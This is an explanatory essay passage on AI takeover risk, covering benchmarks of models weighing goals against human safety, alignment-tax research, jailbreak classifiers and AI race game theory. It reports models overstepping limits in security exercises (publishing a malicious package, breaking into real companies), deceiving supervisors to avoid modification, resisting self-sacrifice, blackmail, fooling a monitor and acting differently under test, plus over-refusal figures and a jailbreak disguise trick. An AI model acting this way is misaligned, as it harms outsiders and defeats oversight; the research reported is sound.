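The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's 85 per cent chance that the AI cares slightly. The reader who imagined the AI with points for stars put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He gave 1 per cent to preferences formed in training, because he thought that developers who could instil the right kind of caring would also have prevented the takeover. He gave another 1 per cent to deals with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens. If 15 per cent replaces 85 in Greenblatt's calculation and nothing else changes, the AI has a slight motive that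 is enough to spare people only about 13 per cent of the time. Industry would then kill most people in the great majority of takeovers. No experiment has settled which figure is closer to the truth.

John Clark Levin, in a comment on the notes, expected a more extreme outcome in one direction or the other. Levin doubted that people would die passively as a side effect of industry. If the oceans were about to boil, they would fight desperately and either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. Societies also tend to hold up under attack until their defences fail, and then suffer enormous losses. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed. Similarly, most aircraft accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

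Levin also questioned whether a rogue AI would calculate its losses in galaxies at all. When present models defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and a more powerful AI might do the same.

His figures cover every outcome, including those without a takeover. He gave a 29 per cent chance that an AI kills everyone or keeps only a tiny fraction of humanity in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. He calculated that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent.

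The 89 per cent seems to come from treating the first two groups as all the takeovers there are. If half of people die on average in the middle group, the sum is

(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 0.89

This almost rules out an AI that takes control and spares nearly everyone, which slight caring is supposed to make possible. Levin's examples give good reason to doubt that an AI would kill about half of humanity, but Greenblatt's 50 per cent doesn't predict that, because it is an average over very different outcomes. The aircraft figures show that disasters often end at one extreme or the other, but they don't help estimate how often an AI that had already taken control would choose to let people live.

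## Tests of whether present models accept a cost to protect people

Researchers can give a present-day language model a goal that conflicts with people's safety and record which of the two the model gives up. Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would give up a tiny share of its resources to keep people alive.

### Injured workers and damaged furniture

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) casts the model as a manager. In one scenario it runs a farm and has to beat the industry's average efficiency by 10 per cent. It must choose between an option that meets the target but injures some workers and one that injures nobody but misses the target. The scenarios also put the model under pressure, for instance by making the harm rare and hard to trace or by having rival companies already accept it.

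A model could do well on such a test without valuing people, because it may have learned to avoid any option that sounds damaging. Simhi and colleagues therefore added a control set, in which the effective option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A model that values people should give up the goal to protect the workers but not to protect the furniture. The table shows how often six models gave up the goal in each set. The figures for objects include the few cases where a model gave no usable answer.

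| Model | Gave up the goal to protect people (%) | Gave up the goal to protect objects (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 3 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 | 15 | 41 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 89 | 59 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 87 | 9 |

Claude Sonnet 4, from the AI company Anthropic, is the safest model by the first column, but it protected furniture nearly as often as people, so most of its caution would have appeared with nobody in danger. GPT-4o chose to harm people more than half the time, but almost all the caution it did show was about people. The difference between caution toward people and caution toward objects is a slightly unfair measure of Sonnet 4, which was already so careful with objects that it could not be much more careful with people.

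The models that chose harmful options generally also rated them as harmful. Simhi and colleagues had the models compare the options on a scale where 1 means that the effective option is much more harmful to people and 4 is neutral. Human raters gave the scenarios involving harm to people an average of 2.1. Qwen3-8B rated the effective option as more harmful than the human raters did, with an average of 1.1, but still chose it about 93 per cent of the time.

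These models are more than a year old, and a low score doesn't show that a model was completely indifferent to people. Every model became more careful when the share of people at risk rose from 5 to 15 per cent, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do. Harming people also brought a benefit of 10 or 50 per cent in these scenarios, while sparing humanity would probably take less than a billionth of a superintelligence's resources. A model could fail nearly every scenario and still care enough about people to give up that tiny share.

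When the researchers added an instruction to achieve the goal because nothing else mattered, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from protecting people 56 per cent of the time to less than 1 per cent. GPT-5 fell only from 89 to 79 per cent, and Sonnet 4 from 96 to 90 per cent.

### When the model itself is at risk

*The PacifAIst Benchmark* (2025), by Manuel Herrador, presents models with 700 scenarios in which their own continuation is at stake. In one, an AI can stop an explosion from injuring workers only by sending a power surge through its own servers, which will destroy it. Others involve competition for electricity or computing, or a chance to deceive supervisors to avoid modification. The model picks one of four options, and its score is the percentage of the time it puts people first. Of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 90 per cent, and GPT-5 lowest, at 79.

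The test has no equivalent of the furniture, so a model could score well by always picking the noblest-sounding answer. Some of the marking is also debatable. In one scenario, an AI can shoot down a bomber, which will then crash into a school, or let it bomb a factory that houses the AI's backup server. Both choices kill the same number of people. The benchmark treats the school as the correct answer, because choosing the factory would save the server. Gemini chose the factory and said that this avoided targeting a school, a reason many people with no server to protect would also give.

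*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases 150 text adventure games on PacifAIst's scenarios, each playable with or without video. A model must take several steps to save anyone, and it counts as aligned if it consistently puts people first, even if the rescue fails. Every model did worse than on the original single questions. GPT-5, which had come last in Herrador's ranking, fell from 85 to 76 per cent but now came first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the former leader, fell from 85 to 46 per cent and came last among the models that saw the videos.

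Models shown video put people first in 75 to 86 per cent of games where people were in immediate danger, but in only 12 to 62 per cent of games where a model could protect itself by deceiving its supervisors. After a model had chosen to sacrifice itself to save people, the researchers described the damage to it in increasingly alarming terms and let it change its decision. GPT-5 backed out 40 per cent of the time, and 49 per cent with video, while Qwen-Plus, which saw only text, did so 2 per cent of the time.

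GPT-5 also helped write the games and judged the results, which may have favoured it, although its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 89 of 100 sampled games. Like PacifAIst, ConflictBench has no control in which only objects are at risk.

### Putting a price on a life

A model that values people should also care how many of them die. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, measures this by giving models a long series of choices between two outcomes and working out what values would best explain the answers. For N units of some good, such as lives saved in a particular country, the value usually fits the curve

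U(N) = a ln N + b

Amounts of two different goods that have equal U are worth the same to the model, which gives an exchange rate between the goods. GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as worth one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

An indifferent AI would have *a* = 0 for human lives, because one more death would make no difference to it. GPT-4o's answers instead suggest that it puts some value on people, but weighs them in ways that hardly anyone would defend and that its developers presumably never intended.

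The exact rates are not very reliable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues repeated the exercise with five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6, and placed the same choices inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of the models' values held, but the exchange rates typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5, enough to turn ten lives for one into four for one or twenty-five for one.

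### From answers to actions

Whatever answer a model gives in these experiments, nobody dies and the model loses nothing. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) avoids part of this problem by making 20 models carry out the tasks they say they prefer, but an equivalent test of how models value lives would need real victims.

A model that gives safe answers in tests may still act harmfully. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, describes an experiment in which models worked for a fictional company and could send emails. Models from every developer in the experiment sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets, although they did well on ordinary safety tests.

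Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, examined the gap by presenting the same conflicts to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in several ways. In the simplest version the model chose between harm and refusal with a single letter. If p is the probability that it chose harm, its choices roughly followed

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βG − γH

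where G is how important the model considered the goal, H is how severe it considered the harm, and the other letters are constants. This simple sum explained more than half of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had not used to fit it. The model was therefore weighing the harm against the goal, at least when both were spelled out.

Its single-letter choice almost perfectly predicted the action it went on to take with a software tool. But when the model had to find out about the conflict by searching through a mailbox, it did harm less often, and seldom because it refused. In most of the harmless runs it never reached a decision. Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two explanations by writing the rate of harm as

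harmful runs / all runs = (decided runs / all runs) × (harmful runs / decided runs)

A harm rate of 10 per cent could mean that a model reaches a decision in every run and refuses to cause harm in nine out of ten, or that it reaches a decision in only one run in ten and always chooses harm. In the second case, a more capable model with the same preferences would get further in the task and do more damage.

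### Four break-ins during security tests

Claude models have also harmed outsiders in the real world. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. All happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected.

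In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An unreleased model broke into an unrelated system, but stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, tried eight times to give up the task, and then broke into somebody else's machine.

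Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real in only 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away whatever might have stopped them.

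Anthropic edited the records of the incidents and reran the models from that point to find out what would have stopped them. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to say so, but no less likely to continue. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when a message stated outright that its machine was live on the public internet. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real and had assumed that the attack was allowed. A banner forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the company's system from 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

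The incidents are good evidence that a model can harm people as a side effect of a task without wishing to hurt them. They don't show complete indifference, because an AI that gave no weight to outsiders would have had no reason of its own to stop when it learned they were real. Opus 4.7, however, seems to have responded more to a lack of permission than to the harm, and that kind of restraint would protect people only while somebody could refuse permission.

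The incidents do not show models seeking power either. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise, and the harm was to data and accounts, not to anyone's life. The models had also been instructed to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. The September assessment does not cover that incident.

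### Whether the concern would last

Some evidence suggests that training works. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, with an automated tester trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Mythos 5.1. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 extra practice at tasks where the right response was to accept failure. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and the released model's was 4. *Utility Engineering* also found that more capable models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

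The type of training matters too. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), a study of how AI agents treat animals, cites research in which standard training on conversations did not reliably improve models' behaviour in unfamiliar settings. Training on specially written documents improved both what the models said and what they did.

On a pessimistic reading, this concern may not persist as models become more capable. In the simulated break-ins, the older and less capable Opus 4.6 did severe harm in only 21 per cent of runs, so the newest models had improved on Mythos 5 but not on every earlier model. They did much better in a different test, where they could complete the task only by breaking out of a restricted computer environment. Opus 4.6 tried to break out in 56 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5's reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors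 to treat the attack as harmless. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could not.

All these results are harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Some answers in ManagerBench suggested that the model had recognised the test, and such a model may behave better than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's simulation, recognition seems to have had the opposite effect. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly saying that their surroundings were fake. Their behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat people they believed to be real, though a model can be wrong about whether its surroundings are fake, as Mythos 5 had already shown.

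None of these models held the kind of power over the people in its scenario that an AI would hold after a takeover. Their developers could still retrain them or switch them off, and had rewarded them for appearing careful. A model that protects people because it values them and one that does so because training rewarded it could give identical answers in every test described here. The two might behave differently once nobody could correct them, but researchers cannot safely create that situation to find out.

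## What aligned behaviour costs a developer

The alignment tax is the combined delay, running costs and lost performance that come with aligning a model. If the tax is small, a careful company can align its models and still keep up with careless rivals.

Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to a talk Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The EA Forum's reading list on the subject includes Yudkowsky's 2017 article *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, so an early version of the idea was about delay.

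The tax can be written as a fraction. Let V be the value of the best AI that a developer could build with a certain amount of money and time while ignoring alignment, and let Vₐ be the value of the best aligned AI it could build with the same money and time. Then

tax = 1 − Vₐ / V

At the zero-tax extreme that markovial and Dakara describe, Vₐ equals V. At the other extreme, Vₐ is zero and the tax is 1. Some people call this an unlimited tax because no amount of extra money would buy an aligned AI as useful as the unaligned one. The tax is negative if aligned models are worth more to customers.

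### One-off costs and running costs

Developers bear some alignment costs once for each model, such as research, safety training and months of testing. They bear others every time somebody uses the model, such as extra computing, refused requests and worse answers.

One-off spending takes a larger share of a small company's income. A $20 million safety programme takes 0.2 per cent of a year's income from a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 20 per cent from one that earns $100 million. Research also costs rivals less once somebody publishes it, because they can copy the method. A running cost of 1 per cent takes the same share from both companies, and it continues for as long as the model is on sale.

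Delaying a release is a one-off setback, and having more customers doesn't make it smaller for a big company. If a new model stays ahead of its rivals for only four months, a month of extra testing could use up a quarter of that lead.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike similarly divides the tax into lost performance, development costs and added time before release. Leike argues that companies in a very competitive market can't accept a large tax unless somebody enforces the same standards on everyone. But even a company without rivals would have reasons to avoid the tax, since customers pay less for a weaker model and delays lose sales. Competition strengthens this incentive. The incentive is weaker for an AI used only for a company's own safety research, because that AI doesn't have to win customers.

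### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Moonshot therefore removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

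Moonshot measured the effect with a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, while the released model solved 81 per cent and so failed twice as often. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent, so the cuts put Moonshot's model behind a rival it would otherwise have beaten.

The loss looks smaller beside the progress from one model to the next. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3 per cent of the tasks, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. That progress also limits how much the cuts protect anyone, because a criminal who downloads the new model gets one that solves more than twice as many of these tasks as the old one.

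Most customers want a model for other work, and there Kimi K3.1 Pro remained competitive despite the cuts. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7 per cent, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects it scored 61.2 per cent, up from 55.95 for K3, according to Kimi's launch post. These scores don't show whether the cuts made the model worse at coding, because that would require a comparison with the uncut version.

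Moonshot wanted a lower hacking score, so it counts as a cost only to the extent that customers would have paid for the missing skill, for instance to test their own defences.

### Safety training and lost reasoning

The largest measured taxes come from academic experiments on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with the model s1.1-32B. Learning to reason had raised its average accuracy on maths and science tests from 41 to 63 per cent, but also the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully, from 17 to 60 per cent.

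The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one set of examples, DirectRefusal, every refusal followed the same short reasoning. Training on this set cut harmful answers to less than 1 per cent, but accuracy fell to 32 per cent, lower than before the model had learned to reason. A second set, SafeChain, had long and varied reasoning. It lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31 per cent of the questions.

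Training took ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain, on eight chips, so the one-off expense was trivial. Nearly all of the developer's loss was ongoing, because the trained model gave worse answers to everything else.

Much of the tax came from training the model to write in another model's style, and had little to do with safety. The SafeChain results first suggested this. Those examples came from a DeepSeek model, and they hardly damaged another model trained to reason like DeepSeek's, which lost 1 point on a science test where s1.1-32B lost 7. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a smaller model, s1.1-7B, reword the safety examples before it was trained on them. With the original DirectRefusal examples, its accuracy fell from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. With the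 reworded ones, it fell only to 48.7 per cent, and its safety score was 96.3 instead of 99.5.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the conflict during training itself. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. Let g_s be the direction of change that safety training calls for, let g_r be the direction that reasoning training calls for, and let η be the size of the step. Compared with a step of reasoning training alone, adding the safety training costs roughly

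tax per step ≈ −η (g_s · g_r)

The product g_s · g_r is negative when the two directions conflict, which makes the tax positive. In that case the method removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

new g_s = g_s − (g_s · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

Suppose a model had only two weights. Safety training would raise the first by 2 and lower the second by 1, while reasoning training would raise the second by 1. The dot product of these two updates is −1, which means they conflict, so the method keeps the safety change to the first weight and drops the one to the second. Real training steps are not infinitely small, so some reasoning ability is still lost, but Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how much.

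The table compares average reasoning scores before and after safety training. The three papers used different tests, so the changes are only roughly comparable.

| Paper | Model | Safety training | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 | −30.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 | −7.1 |
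| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | −39.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, reworded | 57.8 | 48.7 | −9.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 | +0.5 |

The apparent tax of zero in the last row leaves out a rise in unnecessary refusals. Sun and colleagues also gave a 7-billion-parameter model harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It refused about 5 per cent of them before safety training and 48 per cent afterwards, or 22 per cent when the researchers added training meant to prevent such refusals. Ordinary users seldom send such requests, so they would notice far fewer refusals, but a nurse asking about overdoses might notice many.

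The comparison with the original model also favours the aligned model, because SAVeR² mixes safety examples with maths and coding problems, which could improve reasoning by themselves. A rival could train only on those problems, and the competition claim depends on how the aligned model compares with that rival's model.

A 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, concluded that the fixes known by then reduced the tax but left a slight loss. That still seems about right, and the trend is encouraging. However, most of these experiments used small models and fairly crude training, and the huge losses in the earlier ones are weak evidence of what a leading company would lose.

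### Guards that check every conversation

Companies can also add safeguards without changing the model. In 2025 Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were built to counter jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but needed 23.7 per cent more computing and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

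Those are running costs, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that they "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Attackers had also learned to disguise answers, for instance by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so better classifiers had to assess the question and answer together. This at first raised the cost of the classifiers by half.

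The researchers then stopped using the compute-heavy guard on everything. In the final system, a simple detector checks signals that the model has already computed while writing its answer, which takes almost no extra computing. It passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds about 1 per cent to computing and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, or 500 in a million, down from 3,800. It was also harder to beat. In 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness and no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions.

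A rival without safeguards could have noticeably undercut the first version on price. A 1 per cent difference would be hard to notice among the other reasons models differ in price. Jailbreaks also reduce a model's performance. Two of the attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards may get worse help.

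### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

A reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, gives people a chance to catch it planning something harmful. Developers can easily lose that chance through training. OpenAI's 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring* describes rewarding models for reasoning that passed a monitor's check. A little of this training made the models more capable and better behaved, but with too much, they kept cheating and stopped writing down that they intended to. The paper suggests that developers may need to accept a "monitorability tax" by giving up this kind of training, and OpenAI has since said that it aims not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

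OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses the same phrase for a different tradeoff. A small model that reasons at length can nearly match a large one that reasons briefly, and its behaviour is easier for a monitor to predict because it writes out more of its reasoning. The developer pays for more computing and gives up a little capability, and customers may wait longer for an answer.

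Long reasoning is expensive, so companies have a reason to shorten it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and had another model rate how complete and readable its reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained the model further, rewarding it more when its answer was easier to predict from that reasoning than from other reasoning it had written for the same question. This restored 56 per cent of the lost score and kept 80 per cent of the savings in length. On competition maths, it restored only 24 per cent of the lost score and kept 73 per cent of the savings.

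A company could therefore recover roughly half the lost readability on the science questions by giving up a fifth of the savings. It is less certain that companies will do so, because customers see the price and the speed but may never look at the reasoning.

### When alignment pays for itself

A language model trained only to predict text is an awkward product. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Companies turned such models into assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers had worked on this method to make AI do what people want, and it also made models that people would pay for.

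The same method can lower a model's scores in translation and reading comprehension, according to the 2025 survey. The tax can still be negative, because V in the formula is the value of the product, not a test score. A model that translates slightly worse can be worth far more because it does what the user asks. Sun and colleagues' definition of the safety tax doesn't allow negative values, since it counts only losses in reasoning and treats any gain as zero. However, their formula for a single training step gives a negative tax when safety and reasoning training push the weights in similar directions, because g_s · g_r is then positive.

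In *CoT Monitoring*, light training against a monitor improved both capability and behaviour. OpenAI found that a model's reasoning became easier to monitor in the early stages of reinforcement learning, the ordinary training that makes it better at solving problems. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports a similar gain, but it also reports that letting a model write at greater length during training can raise performance while reducing that gain. The benefit seems to come early and may not last as developers train models more intensively.

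Rinehart (2026) goes further in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, arguing that competition itself has improved alignment because pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations designed to bring out deception, sabotage or flattery, while a second model scores the results. Rinehart quotes Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic: "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". This means developers can try a change, see whether the score improves and try again, as they do with coding tests.

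Misalignment scores on Petri fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. This is good evidence that competition does not always make models less aligned. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, because companies may also have acted out of conviction or fear of regulators. Rinehart reports progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but calls xAI "a different story altogether". Since xAI faces the same competition, competition alone was evidently not enough to make a company's models more aligned.

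Chasing an audit score also carries a risk that chasing a coding score doesn't, because a model can do well in an audit by recognising that it is being audited, whereas a program either runs or fails. Anthropic's reruns of its security incidents have shown that newer models behave differently when they think their surroundings are fake.

Rinehart relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies become safer mainly by trying things, absorbing the damage and learning from it. That describes most product safety reasonably well, but it fits an AI takeover badly, since people might not be able to correct anything afterwards. Rinehart accepts that nobody can guarantee the trend will continue in much more capable models, and wants alignment researchers to learn fast enough to stay ahead.

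### The alignment that sells

A company that buys an AI agent to handle its accounts wants it to follow instructions, keep data private and admit mistakes. The company will pay more for a model that does these things reliably, so competition encourages developers to build one. But the company has much less reason to pay for the safety of people it has no dealings with.

Kimi K3 shows how far serving users can be from protecting other people. British and American government testers found that its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking and that it helped "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model did what its users asked, but the people whose computers it could help to attack were not its customers. Moonshot later removed some training material, which made the next model less skilled at hacking than it would otherwise have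 been, but this doesn't by itself make a model less willing to help with hacking.

Anthropic's classifiers protect potential victims of an attack, and customers mostly don't ask for them. They make the product worse for someone who wants help with a nerve agent, and occasionally give a chemistry student a pointless refusal. A developer might still pay for them because its staff care, or because an attack made with its model would ruin the company. They take 1 per cent of computing, so a developer doesn't need a strong motive to pay for them.

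Neither obedience nor safeguards around the model would necessarily help people after an AI takeover. An obedient AI protects people because somebody instructs it to, and after a takeover it would no longer have to follow those instructions. It could also switch off the safeguards. People would then depend on whether the AI itself valued their lives at all, which customers cannot check before buying.

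Some of the work that sells could still help. Petri and readable reasoning make researchers more likely to notice when a model's concern for people is shallow, and companies will keep improving both if they also catch ordinary faults. But every tax measured so far is for better behaviour in systems that people can still switch off. Nobody has shown how to build a superintelligence that would reliably keep protecting people, so nobody knows yet whether its tax would be closer to 0 or to 1.

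## What models of an AI race predict

How much a developer will spend on safety depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. A race to the bottom ends in such an equilibrium.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

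A team that succeeds safely gets 1, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds safely, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's capability is public and the best team leads the next by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Winning that way is worth at most s − d, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to challenge if

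s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ d/e

The leader chooses the highest safety that doesn't invite a challenge, which is d/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. The second team could win only by cutting its safety to 0.1, and it can get the same value by letting the leader win, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With an enmity of 0.2, the leader's safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent.

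According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a firm may be less concerned about losing the race if being first brings only a modest advantage, or if a disaster would damage an economy it depends on. A windfall clause, in which AI companies promise to share exceptionally large profits, could have the same effect by leaving the losers with more.

The chance of disaster also depends on the number of teams and what they know. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from their formulas.

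| What each team knows | Two teams (%) | Five teams (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 60 |
| Only its own | 33 | 67 |
| Everyone's | 42 | 67 |

Extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public or completely unknown. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger when capability matters enough. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 per cent. In that case only teams with low capability take risks, and they are less likely to win against more rivals.

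Knowledge increases the danger in this model because a team that sees a close rival cuts its safety sharply. Teams with a comfortable lead become more careful, but not by enough to make up for it. Complete ignorance is always safest, but public information can be safer than private information if both μ and e are low.

### Why close rivals take more risks

The political scientist Allan Dafoe describes competitive pressure as how much a little more effort raises a competitor's chance of winning. The pressure is weak if one side is far ahead or the result depends mostly on luck. It is strongest when the rivals are evenly matched and effort decides the winner.

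A formula from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries, shows how large the difference can be. If both countries hold back, the leading one wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/σ))

where d is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. If the leader races while the other holds back, its odds of winning are multiplied by exp((1 − s)/σ), where s is the safety level of a country that races, set at 0.85.

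When the countries are level and σ is 0.1, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. At the same σ, a country with a lead of 0.5 already has a chance above 99 per cent, so racing adds almost nothing. When the countries are level and σ is 1, luck matters far more, and racing raises the chance only from 50 to 54 per cent.

### Releasing too early or waiting too long

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI now or test it privately for one period. A safe product earns a monopolist 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs it L in liability. Release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm withdraws it if it is not. If both firms release now, they split the market and any liability. If only one does and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market, a share k, after the other enters.

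Suppose testing catches every fault, L is 1, k is 0.8 and each product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases now loses 0.10 on average in the first period (0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10). The two firms would earn most in total if both waited for their test results. But a firm that releases first gains an extra 0.3 of the later market if both products are safe. If the other firm's product is unsafe, releasing first brings no extra market share, because the other firm never competes.

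If the two products' faults are unrelated, both are safe about 20 per cent of the time, and a firm gains an average of 0.061 by going first. That is less than the 0.10 it would lose by releasing alone, but more than the 0.05 it would lose if both released. Each firm therefore releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

Suppose the products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, with a 45 per cent chance that both are. Releasing first then gains 0.135, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues consider this similarity realistic because developers adapt many AI systems from a small set of underlying models.

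Similarity can also make firms wait too long. If one product reveals whether the other is safe, each firm would like its rival to go first. Suppose the products are equally safe or unsafe, with a 60 per cent chance of being unsafe, testing catches three-quarters of unsafe products, and k is 0.6. The model then gives a firm these profits over the two periods:

| The firm's choice | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
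|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Wait | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn 0.07, although they would have earned 0.10 each if both had released early. The waiting is excessive only from the firms' point of view. If an unsafe product would do enormous harm to the public, and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early.

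Liability can correct part of the problem. If a safe product gives consumers a benefit C for each 1 of profit, and an unsafe one does total harm D, the right liability is

L = D / (1 + C)

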